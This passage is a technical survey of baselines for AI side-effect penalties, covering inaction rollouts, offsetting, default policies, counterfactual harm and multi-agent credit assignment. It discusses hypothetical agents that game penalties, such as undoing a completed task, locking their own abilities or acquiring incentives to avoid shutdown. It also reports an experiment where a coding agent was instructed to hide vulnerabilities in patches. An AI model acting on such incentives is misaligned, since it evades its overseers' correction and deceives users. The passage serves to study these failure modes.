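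If the guessed effect set omits the followers, the altered history has the leader on night 0 and the followers on night 1. That history can never occur, but the formula still assigns it a reward. If that reward is 3, the leader's credit for choosing night 1 is 1 − 3 = −2, and the leader learns to choose night 0. To correct this, Wolpert and Tumer revised the guess during the run by observing which variables were correlated with the agent's earlier state.

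### Comparing long-run returns

Value-based methods keep the actual history and compare predicted returns instead. COMA's critic predicts the team's return from the current step onward, so the 10 from the valve counts when the robot opens it. Compared with a no-op, opening is worth 9 − 0 = 9. At step 2, all the robot's actions have the same predicted return, so its credit there is 0 and the total is 9. The subtracted term at step 2 still depends on the robot's action at step 1, but this no longer matters because the prediction at step 1 already included that action's consequences.

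The attainable utility penalty makes a similar comparison for each auxiliary goal. In Naiff and Goel's formulation, it compares the most reward the agent could get for that goal after its action with the most it could get after a no-op.

COMA's critic evaluates an action as if the agents will carry on with their current policies afterward. Attainable utility evaluates it as if the agent will then do whatever best serves the auxiliary goal. Suppose one auxiliary goal is a dry floor, and the robot could still shut the valve one step after opening it. Opening the valve then hardly changes how well the robot could achieve a dry floor, so the penalty is almost zero. At the next step the robot walks away and the room floods. The room would also have flooded if the robot had stood still at that step, so walking away isn't penalized either. If nobody could shut the valve in time, the robot would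 be penalized for the flood as soon as it opened the valve. On their own, attainable utility and relative reachability therefore count delayed harm only when the agent can no longer prevent it.

### Inaction rollouts

Stepwise penalties can miss delayed effects, and the usual fix is an inaction rollout, a simulated future in which the agent does nothing from a given state onward. In the standard example, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is still whole. When it hits the ground, the stepwise baseline also contains a broken vase, because the vase was already falling in the previous state. To catch the effect, the designer simulates inaction from both the state after the drop and the state that would have followed a no-op. The vase breaks in the first simulation and stays on its ledge in the second.

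Krakovna and colleagues built this into their deviation measures in the revised version of their 2018 paper. Let $I^k(s)$ be the state that the world reaches from $s$ after $k$ no-ops, and let $V_x(s)$ be the value of a state according to some source of value $x$, such as how reachable a particular state is. The rollout value averages $V_x$ over the simulated future:

$$RV_x(s) = (1 - \gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, V_x\big(I^k(s)\big)$$

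Relative reachability and attainable utility then use $RV_x$ in place of $V_x$ and otherwise stay the same.

Let $V$ be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken. If the vase breaks three steps after the drop, its rollout value is $(1-\gamma)(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2) = 1 - \gamma^3$. The baseline rollout value is 1, so the deviation is $\gamma^3$, or 0.97 with a discount factor of 0.99. Without rollouts, the deviation would be 0. The agent is penalized once, when it lets go. After that, the vase breaks in both simulations, so the deviation is 0.

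The discount factor also determines how much distant harm counts. A vase that takes 100 steps to break gives a deviation of only 0.37.

In a deterministic world there is no need to simulate the whole future at every step, because the definition implies

$$RV_x(s) = (1 - \gamma)\, V_x(s) + \gamma \, RV_x\big(I(s)\big)$$

(The version printed in the paper also multiplies the last term by $1 - \gamma$, which doesn't follow from the definition and would all but erase the later steps.)

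Turner and colleagues used a simpler rule that compares the two simulated futures at a single later moment. This is easier to compute, but it doesn't count anything that happens afterward. If they compared the futures ten steps ahead, an agent could avoid a penalty for dropping a vase that takes twelve steps to land.

### The open door and the red light

In 2020, Krakovna argued in a paper with colleagues and in a forum post that inaction rollouts still miss an important kind of delayed effect. Sometimes a task requires an action that will cause harm later unless the agent intervenes. With a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the harm when it takes the action, and then has no reason to prevent it.

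The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues illustrates this with an agent that has to go to the store. It must open the front door to leave the house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Count a broken vase as a deviation of 1, and ignore discounting and the position of the door. The agent then pays:

| What the agent does | On opening the door | At the next step | Total |
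|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Closes it, with a losses-only measure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Closes it, with an absolute-value measure | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The agent receives a penalty of 1 for opening the door because the vase breaks in the simulated future where it does nothing more. Closing the door does not cancel this penalty. If the penalty uses absolute values, the agent is penalized again for closing the door, because the vase would break if it did nothing on the doorstep but stays whole if it closes the door.

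With an initial inaction baseline, the agent would compare the actual world with one where it had stayed at home and the vase was whole. It would be penalized for the broken vase at every remaining step, so it would close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended the initial baseline over the stepwise one, reversing the preference in their earlier paper.

Vika's post adds the example of a car that has to drive along a straight road to point B. Once the car has accelerated, a no-op keeps it moving at the same speed. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. In a rollout of no-ops from the moment the car accelerates, it runs the pedestrian over, so the agent receives the penalty for the accident as soon as it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. At the light, carrying on is the default, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

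Raising the penalty weight doesn't help. Suppose that reaching B earns 10, that stopping at the light costs 1 in lost time, and that the accident is a deviation of 1. Assume a losses-only measure, and let the episode end one step after the crossing, so that both baselines charge for the accident once:

| What the car does | Stepwise with rollouts, β = 5 | Stepwise with rollouts, β = 20 | Initial inaction, β = 5 | Initial inaction, β = 20 |
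|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs the red light | 5 | −10 | 5 | −10 |
| Stops, then drives on | 4 | −11 | 9 | 9 |

With the stepwise baseline, running the light scores 1 more than stopping at every value of β. A heavier penalty only makes the car stay parked. With the initial inaction baseline, at either weight, the car stops at the light and then drives on.

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that a penalty requires some understanding of what things are, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon startled off the road is fine. Vika replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set up, including the pigeon's flight. The deviation measure must then assign a larger penalty to the pedestrian's death. Relative reachability and attainable utility do this because a death eliminates more options.

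### When should an agent undo its own work?

Closing the door and braking at the light are both examples of offsetting, as was putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. An initial inaction baseline encourages offsetting in all three cases and a stepwise baseline removes the incentive for it, so a designer who wants the door closed and the vase left safe gets only one of the two from either baseline.

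Lindner and colleagues decide whether the agent should undo an effect by the role it plays in the task, which is information that neither baseline contains. The agent should close the door, because opening it was only a means of getting to the store, but it should leave the vase safe, because that was the purpose of the task.

Naiff and Goel suggest that a short-term incentive to offset is often useful, as when a robot fetching groceries should close the door before it leaves, and may do little harm otherwise. They consider it more dangerous to reverse a change made long ago, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. If a robot took down a fence last year and the neighbours have since laid a path across the gap, rebuilding the fence would be a new side effect.

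They also describe a penalty that Griffin and colleagues proposed in 2022. At each step the agent pays for the increase in its distance from the baseline, and gets a refund if the distance shrinks. With $d_t$ for the distance at step $t$, the discounted payments add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\, d_{t+1} - d_t\big) = \gamma^T d_T - d_0$$

All the intermediate terms cancel, and $d_0$ is normally 0, so only the final state matters. An agent that opens a door and closes it again receives no net penalty, which is the right result in the door example. But with an initial inaction baseline, the robot on the conveyor belt would also have its earlier penalty cancelled if it broke the vase it had rescued.

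### Rewarding a lasting result or restarting the baseline

Vika proposes two solutions, both of which use the initial inaction baseline. One is to reward the agent in every state where the task remains done, like the robot that is rewarded for each step on which the vase is whole. The argument is that the reward function describes what the task is meant to achieve and the penalty covers all impact, so the reward has to compensate for the impact that the task needs.

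Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- The states that follow a completed task can have harmful side effects of their own. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent pursue those states regardless.
- Many tasks have no state that marks completion, and earn rewards here and there throughout an episode.
- An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

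The first and third objections depend on how far the reward exceeds the penalty. Suppose β is 1 and the finished task deviates from the baseline by 0.5 per step. To prevent offsetting, the reward per step must be above 0.5. At a reward of 0.6, the agent would accept up to 0.1 per step in further side effects to keep the task done, and it would lose 10 if it were switched off with 100 steps left. At a reward of 2, it would accept up to 1.5 per step and lose 150 from the same shutdown. A designer could limit both problems by keeping the reward just above 0.5, but would have to know the size of the deviation in advance. The second objection is harder to answer, because a robot that sorts parcels all day has no finished state to reward.

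Vika's other remedy keeps the original reward and restarts the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. When the robot collects its reward for rescuing the vase, the rescued vase becomes part of the baseline, so the robot has nothing to offset. On the trip to the store, the agent gets its reward only on arrival, so it still has a reason to close the door behind it.

This hybrid needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. Otherwise the agent could drop a vase from a building just before earning a reward, and the falling vase would become part of the new baseline. Rewards must also be rare, because if the designer adds a small reward for every step towards the store, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise baseline again. Even with rare rewards, a courier that left the door open on its first delivery would have no reason to close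 it on its second.

The initial inaction baseline also has a practical drawback, which is that the agent must know how much time has passed to find the matching moment in the baseline. A stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state (the Markov property), which suits standard learning methods. Vika suggests drawing one baseline state at random from the initial inaction rollout and using it throughout. Another option is to compute a single penalty at the start by simulating the agent's policy and the inaction policy for the same random number of steps and comparing the results. This requires a model of everything the agent might do, whereas an inaction rollout requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

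Lindner and colleagues prefer a new baseline that distinguishes the two kinds of offsetting. For a task with a clear goal state, they suggest drawing a causal graph of the agent and its surroundings. The agent should not undo anything the goal state directly causes, since that is a consequence of the task, but it may undo everything else. In the belt example, getting the vase to safety causes it to stay whole, so the robot should not undo that effect. Being at the store doesn't cause the front door to be open, so the agent may close it. The proposal assumes that someone can supply the graph, and they leave tasks without a goal state as an open problem.

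### Jumping without landing

An inaction rollout also gives misleading results for actions that only make sense as part of a sequence. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout, it takes off and then does nothing, so it cannot prepare for its landing. The agent is then penalized for a crash that would not have happened if it had kept acting.

They suggest simulating what the agent's current policy would do instead. In the door example, an agent whose policy is to close the door would then get no penalty for opening it, and an agent whose policy is to walk off would be penalized for the vase. This is fairer, but the penalty is set before the agent reaches the doorstep. By then, an agent that planned to close the door has already avoided the penalty for the vase, and if the measure counts only losses, walking away adds no further penalty. A learning method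 that considers only future rewards would then teach it to save the effort of closing the door. As its policy changed, it would start being penalized for the vase when it opened the door, but that would still give it no reason to close the door afterwards.

The three assumptions about what the agent does next give different answers for the flooding valve:

| Assumed behaviour after the action | Where it is used | A flood that the agent could still stop | A flood that nobody can stop |
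|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever best serves each goal | Attainable utility and relative reachability without rollouts | Missed | Counted |
| Nothing | Inaction rollouts | Counted, even if the agent goes on to stop it | Counted |
| The agent's current policy | COMA's critic, and Lindner and colleagues' proposal | Counted if the policy would let it happen | Counted |

Naiff and Goel consider choosing a policy for the next several steps and comparing its outcome with doing nothing for the same time. The agent can then plan its landing, and closing the door counts in its favour. They point out that this amounts to an initial inaction baseline limited to those steps. During those steps, the agent has both a reason and the means to offset the results of its task. Effects that arrive later are not counted.

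### Paying to restrict one's own choices

In a comment on Vika's post, Armstrong raised a different objection, that the stepwise inaction penalty makes an agent dynamically inconsistent. Such an agent would accept a loss now to limit what it can do later. That can make sense in a game against opponents, but an agent alone in a fixed world should have no reason to do it.

Suppose a robot's path to its goal passes a red button, and pressing the button is one of its auxiliary goals under attainable utility. The robot has no interest in pressing it. If the button is $k$ steps away, the attainable value is $0.9^k$. The robot starts five steps from the button, comes within two steps of it and ends up five steps away again. It pays for every change in the attainable value, on the way in and on the way out:

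$$2 \times (0.9^2 - 0.9^5) \approx 0.44$$

If the robot first locks its arm so that it cannot press the button for the next 11 steps, the attainable value falls from $0.9^5$ to $0.9^{11}$, which gives a penalty of about 0.28. Walking towards the button then makes no difference to how soon the robot could press it, so the rest of the journey adds no penalty. Locking the arm gives up only an action that the robot was never going to take, yet it lowers the total penalty by 0.16. The robot will therefore lock its arm if β times 0.16 outweighs the loss from using a step to do so.

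This incentive arises because attainable utility depends on what the agent could do, so the agent can lower its penalty by changing its own abilities. Resetting the baseline at each step isn't the cause, since the incentive also exists under an initial inaction baseline. There, a robot that had to work two steps from the button would be penalized at every step for being closer to it than in the baseline, and it could avoid the penalty by arranging that its arm always needed five steps' notice. A measure that only counted unbroken vases would give the robot no reason to lock its arm, with or without inaction rollouts, because locking the arm doesn't change the number of vases.

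## What if doing nothing is not a safe or neutral default?

Krakovna and colleagues ended their paper on relative reachability with a problem they had not solved. In their example, a self-driving car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing at any point, and a crash would spill the coffee in the cup holder. Under a stepwise inaction baseline, the car can therefore spill the coffee without a penalty.

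To see how far the problem goes, count an intact car as worth 10 and a full cup as worth 1, and suppose that a single no-op is enough to cause the crash. The penalties at one bend are then:

| What the car does | No-op baseline, losses only | No-op baseline, absolute values | "Follow the road" baseline, either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers and keeps the coffee | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Steers and spills the coffee | 0 | 10 | 1 |
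| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 11 |

With a no-op baseline, the comparison is to a future in which the car crashes, so a losses-only penalty is zero whatever the car does, even if it crashes. Using absolute values is worse, because it penalizes the car for staying on the road, where it remains very different from a wreck, and reduces the penalty if the car spills the coffee. Inaction rollouts don't help, since steering for one more step only postpones the crash and both simulated futures end in a wreck.

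Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default. This gives sensible penalties, but they point out that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. For example, following the road would not work as a default for a robot that carries trays.

### Taking over midway

Lindner and colleagues extend the problem to any task that needs continuous control. A cleaning robot can usually stop at any moment without harm, but a car on a highway can't.

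An initial inaction baseline avoids the problem if the car starts the trip parked, because the comparison is with a car that never left the garage. It fails if the agent takes over from a human driver at full speed. The baseline then begins with a moving car and nobody steering, so the car crashes within seconds and stays wrecked. An hour later, the agent can still spill the coffee without penalty. If the penalty uses absolute values, the agent even has a reason to wreck the car once it has collected its reward for arriving, just as the robot had a reason to put the rescued vase back on its belt.

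In this case, an agent that does nothing is very different from no agent at all, because the human would have kept driving if nobody had deployed the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* formalizes this distinction with a separate rule, $P_\emptyset$, for how the world changes when nobody has deployed the agent, alongside the usual rules for how it changes after each of the agent's actions. Armstrong and Levinstein's "never switched on" baseline makes the same comparison.

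Deploying an agent that does nothing can be much worse than not deploying it, even when inaction does no damage. In the paper's gridworld example, people keep improving the world if nobody deploys the agent, but once somebody does, only the agent's actions change the world. The world without the agent is worth about 7.8 in total discounted reward, with 4.1 coming from the world's current state and 3.7 from later human activity. A deployed agent that did nothing would lose the 3.7, almost half of the value.

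### Five candidates for the default

A default-policy baseline replaces the no-op with something that an agent, or a person, could reasonably do in the same position. Copying the default costs nothing, so the agent also gets a free pass for any harm that the default would have caused. For the car, the main proposals work out as follows:

| Default | Who supplies it | What it excuses | What it penalizes |
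|---|---|---|---|
| Pull over and stop | Engineers | Arriving late | Spilling the coffee or crashing |
| A less capable trained driver | A training run | Careless habits that its reward overlooks | Harm that takes more skill than it has |
| What people expected | Passengers and other road users | Rough driving, if they are used to it | Unpleasant surprises |
| Handing control to a human | The person at the wheel | Accidents that the person would also have had | Doing worse than the person |
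| A designated action for each situation | Whoever writes the rule for choosing it | Harm that the designated action would also cause | Any change in the evaluators' scores, even an improvement |

Lindner and colleagues suggest using **an expert-designed safe policy** as the baseline, though they warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes an existing standard for self-driving cars that could serve as an example. When the car meets a situation it can't handle, it gives the driver ten seconds to take control. If the driver doesn't react, it flashes its emergency lights, slows down and stops. A fallback like this is easier to write than a complete driving policy because it doesn't have to reach a destination.

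However, Beckers and colleagues also describe a stationary car only eight seconds ahead, which makes a ten-second warning useless. This matters especially for a stepwise baseline, which starts a new comparison from every state the agent visits, so the expert's policy has to be safe from all of them.

In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a less capable ("dumber") policy and using the action it chooses at each step as the baseline, instead of a no-op. The penalized agent would then, in effect, be improving on that policy.

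The weakness is that the dumber policy has to learn from some reward, and if that reward leaves out the coffee, the policy won't learn to avoid spilling it. Suppose it spills the coffee at 30% of bends. If the designer averages the losses-only penalty over the dumber policy's possible actions, the agent's penalty for a spill is 0.7 instead of 1. If the dumber policy always spills the coffee, the penalty is 0.

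The idea works better for harm that takes skill to cause. A weak policy probably wouldn't figure out how to disable its off-switch, so a stronger agent that did so would receive the full penalty. This fits Turner's priorities, since he wrote in the same discussion that he mainly wants impact measures to stop advanced agents from seeking power. He added that if an agent is superhuman, preventing ordinary side effects is hopeless unless it is also stopped from seeking power.

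Another commenter, adamShimi, suggested comparing each outcome with the current state instead. Just before the bend, the car is intact and the cup is full, so the car would be penalized both for crashing and for spilling the cup. Turner liked this idea but thought it would give agents a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is running and able to avoid shutdown would count letting someone switch it off as a big loss.

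The baseline can instead be what people expected the agent to do. Rohin Shah pointed out that a stepwise inaction baseline gives strange results in ordinary traffic. It compares other drivers with drivers who have suddenly fallen unconscious, so everyone has a huge impact on you just by continuing to drive. If the baseline is what you expected, normal driving has almost no impact and a driver who passes out has a large one.

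Krakovna replied that an initial inaction baseline would compare the other drivers with people who had never left their garages. Shah answered that the roads in that baseline would always be empty, so you would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 mph. It is also unclear when a human's "episode" begins.

Krakovna also objected that expectations are subjective and hard to elicit, and that a person may not have a single expectation. These objections are harder to answer. Shah agreed that he had no clear way to turn the idea into code. He had meant it to explain what people call impactful, not to serve as a penalty for an AI system. If it were used as a penalty, an agent could also avoid it by being reliably careless, since people would come to expect the damage.

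**Handing control to a human.** Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021 that an AI system should not make things worse than if the user had handled them alone. Her setting lets the AI either act or delegate to the user at every step, and the baseline is what would happen if it always delegated. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes this as closely related to its own no-agent baseline. In simplified notation, Kosoy's condition is

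$$\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon}\Big[\max\big(V_\upsilon^{\text{user}} - V_\upsilon^{\text{AI}},\; 0\big)\Big] \le \epsilon$$

where $\upsilon$ is one possibility for how the world works and what the user wants, the two $V$ terms are the expected results if the user or the AI is in charge, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Suppose the AI considers two possibilities equally likely. In one it would do 10 better than the user, and in the other 4 worse. It would do 3 better on average, but its expected shortfall is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so it fails the test unless $\epsilon$ is at least 2. The AI can't use a possible gain under one account of the user's wishes to justify a loss under another.

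Always delegating satisfies the condition but is useless. Kosoy suggests improving on this by having the AI pick from the better part of what the user might plausibly do. If it samples from the best fifth of the user's behaviour, an action the user would take 1% of the time can come up at most 5% of the time. This limits the risk from actions that look good only because they would corrupt the user's judgement.

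Delegation gives the right comparison when an agent takes over a moving car from a competent driver. It gives a poor comparison when the driver is asleep, and no comparison when no human could do the task.

**A designated baseline action.** *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a May 2026 extension of attainable utility preservation, allows a different baseline action $a_0(s)$ in each state $s$. Several evaluators, such as smaller AI models, score the available actions. The penalty for action $a$ is the total difference between its scores $q_i$ and those of the baseline action:

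$$\Delta(s, a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s, a) - q_i(s, a_0(s))\big|$$

The agent picks the action with the highest usefulness minus $\lambda$ times this penalty. After each step, the method adjusts the penalty weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the average harm the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ is the step size. Harm above the target makes the agent more cautious, and harm below it makes the agent less so.

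The paper proves that this adjustment controls the long-run rate of harm, but the proof assumes that the baseline action never causes harm. With a no-op baseline on a winding road, the adjustment would make matters worse, because each accident would raise $\lambda$ and push the car closer to doing nothing, which causes accidents.

The experiments use baselines that satisfy the assumption. In one, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. The baseline was the lowest-effort patch, which the experimenters never sabotaged. For about half the issues, they told the agent to hide a vulnerability in its most thorough patch.

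| How the patch was chosen | Issues solved | Vulnerable patches deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| The method, with a 5% target | 14.3% | 5.0% |
| Always the most thorough | 29.0% | 55.0% |

The other experiment used text-based adventure games that have no "do nothing" option. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and only violations above that minimum counted as harm, so the baseline was harmless by definition. In one game, the violation rate was 10.9% with a 10% target, compared with 21.5% for an agent without the penalty.

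These results show that the method can roughly meet a chosen target when it has a safe baseline. In the coding test, it stayed within 1.1 percentage points of the target with four baselines. Finding a safe baseline is a separate problem, which the paper lists among its limitations. Using the least harmful action as the baseline would work on the winding road, where that action is to steer. But this requires a harm score for every action, and a designer whose score already covered the coffee would have much less need for a general penalty.

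### What happens by default, or what should happen?

Several of these proposals require someone to judge what good behaviour looks like, and people disagree about whether a baseline should include such a judgement. In the comments on Vika's post, adamShimi observed that the baseline is sometimes what should happen and sometimes what should not, such as running over a pedestrian. Perhaps an agent should be penalised for changing a good default but not a bad one.

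Vika answered that the baseline only describes what happens by default. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each new environment, and impact measures are meant to avoid needing that input.

Another good reason to keep the baseline descriptive is that a baseline describing an ideal world would penalize an idle agent for everything that fell short of the ideal. The robot that only had to cross a garden would again abandon its errand to replace the wilted flowers.

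A descriptive baseline still has to specify whose behaviour counts as the default. adamShimi felt that killing someone by doing nothing is different from not killing them. Vika replied that the word "killing" already implies responsibility. If nobody had deployed the agent and someone died, the death would not be part of the agent's impact.

Vika's defence is convincing for a warehouse robot when a stranger falls ill across town. It is less convincing for a car already moving towards a pedestrian, since the car is moving only because the agent accelerated. A baseline in which nobody deployed the agent would count the death as the agent's doing, but a one-step baseline at the crossing would not, because the car is already moving by then. The defence therefore supports the no-deployment baseline but not the one-step baseline.

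Lindner and colleagues take a more normative view, since they want the baseline to represent a policy that harms neither the environment nor the agent. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen, but he also recommended his dumber policy as a way to encode "what should happen normally".

Setting the standard too high causes a different problem. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* discusses work by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, who judge an agent against a reference policy that the designer chooses. An agent can do worse than a very good reference policy and still leave everyone better off than they would have been without the agent. For example, a taxi can brake a little harder than a professional chauffeur would without making its passengers worse off than if they had stayed at home.

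A designer could compromise by deciding only how the agent ought to do its job. The default for a driver would be to drive competently, while the rest of the world did what it would have done anyway. The robot in the garden would then be responsible for the flowers only if someone had given it the job of gardening.

### The same dispute about harm

Philosophers face much the same choice when they define harm. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off had it not been performed. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. For an action $a$ that led to outcome $y$, the harm compared with a default action $\bar a$ is

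$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} P\big(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y\big)\, \max\big(0,\; U(\bar a, y^*) - U(a, y)\big)$$

where $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have produced, and $U$ is how well off the person is. This has the same form as a losses-only side-effect penalty, except that the designer measures a person's welfare instead of the state of the world. Richens and colleagues also subtract it from the agent's objective in the same way, multiplied by a weight for how strongly the agent should avoid harm.

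Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to 80% survival, but they differ in whom they save and kill:

| Compared with no treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have died, but survives (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| Would have survived, but dies (harm) | 0% | 10% |
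| Benefit minus harm | 30% | 30% |

An agent that considers only survival rates has no preference between the treatments, but one that gives extra weight to harm chooses treatment 1, as most doctors would.

The default doesn't have to be the option that looks safest. In another of their examples, an investor has put $80 into the stock market and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. If the default is to leave the investment alone, adding $10 can never harm her. Cancelling would leave her worse off than the default about 58% of the time, even though it looks cautious. An agent that penalizes variance never chooses to add the $10, and may cancel instead, because it can't distinguish losses it causes from ordinary market movements.

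### Golf clubs and doctors

Richens and colleagues reject the idea that the default is always to do nothing, although the wording "had it not been performed" suggests it. They would compare a new medicine with a placebo, and judge medical negligence against standard clinical practice. The default is part of the question someone is asking, and they don't offer a general method for choosing it.

A standard puzzle shows why Richens and colleagues want to be free to choose the default. Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, which he would have enjoyed. Compared with giving him the clubs, keeping them harms him. Most people would say that she only failed to benefit him, and Richens and colleagues get this answer by making "keep the clubs" the default. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, so keeping them harms him.

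Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead, which is a level of welfare that the person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it meets three conditions:

1. The person ends up below the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
3. The alternative would not in fact have turned out worse.

The third condition protects someone who causes a small injury to prevent a larger one. Testing both definitions on the same cases gives:

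| Case | Default action, and the resulting harm | Default utility, and the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps her own clubs | Keep them: 0 | Having no clubs: no harm |
| Alice, a shop clerk, keeps clubs that Bob paid for | Hand them over: 1 | Having the clubs: harm |
| Alice keeps her own clubs, and Eve robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared if he had held a club | Keep them: 0 | Not being robbed: harm |
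| A doctor ignores guidelines that call for treatment 1, and the untreated patient dies | Give treatment 1: 0.6 | Being alive: harm, if a treatment would have worked |
| A doctor follows guidelines that call for treatment 2, and it kills the patient | Follow the guidelines: 0 | Being alive: harm, if another choice would have saved the patient |
| A doctor gives treatment 1, and the patient dies of the disease | No treatment: 0 | Being alive: harm, if treatment 2 would have worked |

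Beckers and colleagues object to the result for the doctor who follows the guidelines. If the default is what the doctor did, the formula always gives zero, even when a standard medicine causes a rare and fatal reaction. They also point out that people can be harmed by events that are nobody's action, such as a heart attack, and that a default action makes little sense in such cases.

Richens and colleagues reply that they never claimed the default action was harmless, only that it is harmless compared with itself. To find out whether the medicine was harmful, they say, one should compare it with no treatment. Without treatment, the patient would have had a 50% chance of surviving, so the harm is 0.5. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it lets whoever chooses the default decide the verdict. Richens and colleagues also note that their formula covers natural events if the event takes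 the place of the action.

They raise the robbery as an objection to their own account. Eve clearly harmed Bob, so his default utility must be higher than his welfare after the robbery. But then Alice also meets all three conditions for harm, because giving Bob her clubs would have prevented the robbery. A single default utility for Bob can't reflect that Eve had a duty not to rob him while Alice had no duty to arm him. Default actions can, because they can differ from one person to another.

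A side-effect penalty would run into the same problem. Suppose the wind is about to knock over a vase as a robot walks past, and the default utility is that of an owner with an unbroken vase. A robot that doesn't catch the vase meets all three conditions, so it would have a reason to rescue every vase it could reach. If the default action is to carry on with the errand, the robot has no such reason. A default action therefore suits a side-effect penalty better than a default utility does, as long as the designer doesn't just use whatever the agent usually does. Otherwise, the agent's routine damage would not count, like the standard medicine's fatal side effect.

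Beckers and colleagues regard disagreement about defaults as a strength of their approach, because it shows what people are arguing about. In their example, a hospital's AI system reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors do, but misses one patient's operable tumour. The family compares the patient's death with what a human doctor would probably have achieved. The hospital says that using the system is the best policy, so the comparison should include only outcomes that could have occurred under that policy, a default that excuses the system's mistakes.

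In their stationary-car example, a self-driving car has eight seconds left, too few for the ten-second warning, so it steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, both he and the other driver would have suffered much worse injuries. Compared with doing nothing, then, the car did no harm, and the same reasoning excused spilling the coffee. Bob says that the car should have alerted him, because he would have swerved around the obstacle and escaped unhurt. If the default is to alert him, whether the car harmed him depends on what he would have done.

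## What should the other agents do in the counterfactual?

Whenever an agent shares its world with others, a counterfactual raises the question of what the others would have done. The two fields usually handle this differently. A difference reward replaces one agent's action and keeps everyone else's actions as they were, while an inaction baseline lets people and processes respond to the change.

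Suppose a robot parks in a corridor, and a worker who sees it takes a detour that adds a minute to her walk. If the designer removes the robot from the counterfactual but keeps her actions fixed, she still takes the detour even though the corridor is empty, so the robot is not penalized for the delay. If the counterfactual lets her respond to the robot's absence, she walks straight through, and the robot is penalized for the extra minute.

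Keeping the other agents' actions fixed is correct when everyone acts at the same moment, because nobody can react to a choice they haven't seen. The worker acts later, so her detour is one of the robot's effects. A difference reward that leaves the detour in the baseline gives the robot −1 − (−1) = 0 for parking in the corridor and 0 − 0 = 0 for keeping clear, so the robot has no reason to keep clear. Wolpert and Tumer's clamping fixes this if it is applied to her route as well as the robot's position. The designer then doesn't have to predict what she would have done, but does have to know that the robot affects her route.

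A responsive baseline, such as the stepwise one from Turner and colleagues, requires predicting how the other agents would act in the counterfactual. Another drawback is that an agent can escape a penalty because someone else would have done the same thing. Suppose a robot throws away a box of old letters that a cleaner would have thrown away an hour later. If the cleaner can respond, the letters are gone by the evening in both histories, and the robot's lasting impact is zero. If the cleaner's actions stay fixed, she leaves the box alone in the counterfactual because she had no box to throw away in the real history, and the robot is penalized for the loss of the letters.

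### Three factories and a lake

Both conventions change one agent at a time, which causes trouble when several agents produce an effect together. Suppose a lake dies if at least two of three factories dump waste in it. Dumping saves a factory 1, and the death of the lake costs 6. The fourth column shows how much of the damage would disappear if one dumping factory stopped and the others carried on:

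| Factories dumping | Lake | Team reward | Charge for each dumping factory | Sum of charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alive | 0 | None | 0 |
| One | Alive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | Dead | −4 | 6 | 12 |
| Three | Dead | −3 | 0 | 0 |

When exactly two factories dump, each is charged the full 6, because either could have saved the lake by not dumping. If the third factory dumps too, none of them is charged, because no single factory could then have saved the lake.

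Switching to the shared reward doesn't help. With all three factories dumping, the team reward is −3. If one stops, the lake still dies and the team loses that factory's saving, so the reward falls to −4. Each factory therefore does best to keep dumping, although the team would earn 1 if two of them stopped together. The piano example has the same problem, because neither robot could lift the piano alone.

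Letting the other factories respond can raise or lower a factory's charge. Suppose factories A and B are dumping and C is holding back. If C would start dumping when A stopped, A's charge falls from 6 to 0. Now suppose all three are dumping. If B would stop when A did, A's charge rises from 0 to 6. A's charge then depends on a prediction of what B or C would do.

### Changing several agents at once

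One fix is to remove agents as a group. When all three factories dump, removing A and B together saves the lake, so the pair is responsible for damage of 6.

Wolpert and Tumer similarly suggest putting agents that affect much the same parts of the world in a "subworld" and giving them all essentially the same reward, so that capable learners act, loosely speaking, in a coordinated way. In the lake example, a shared reward for A and B isn't enough. A still loses by stopping alone, because the pair's difference reward is −3 − 1 = −4 when both dump and −4 − 1 = −5 when only B does. The pair has to choose its two actions jointly, as if it were one agent.

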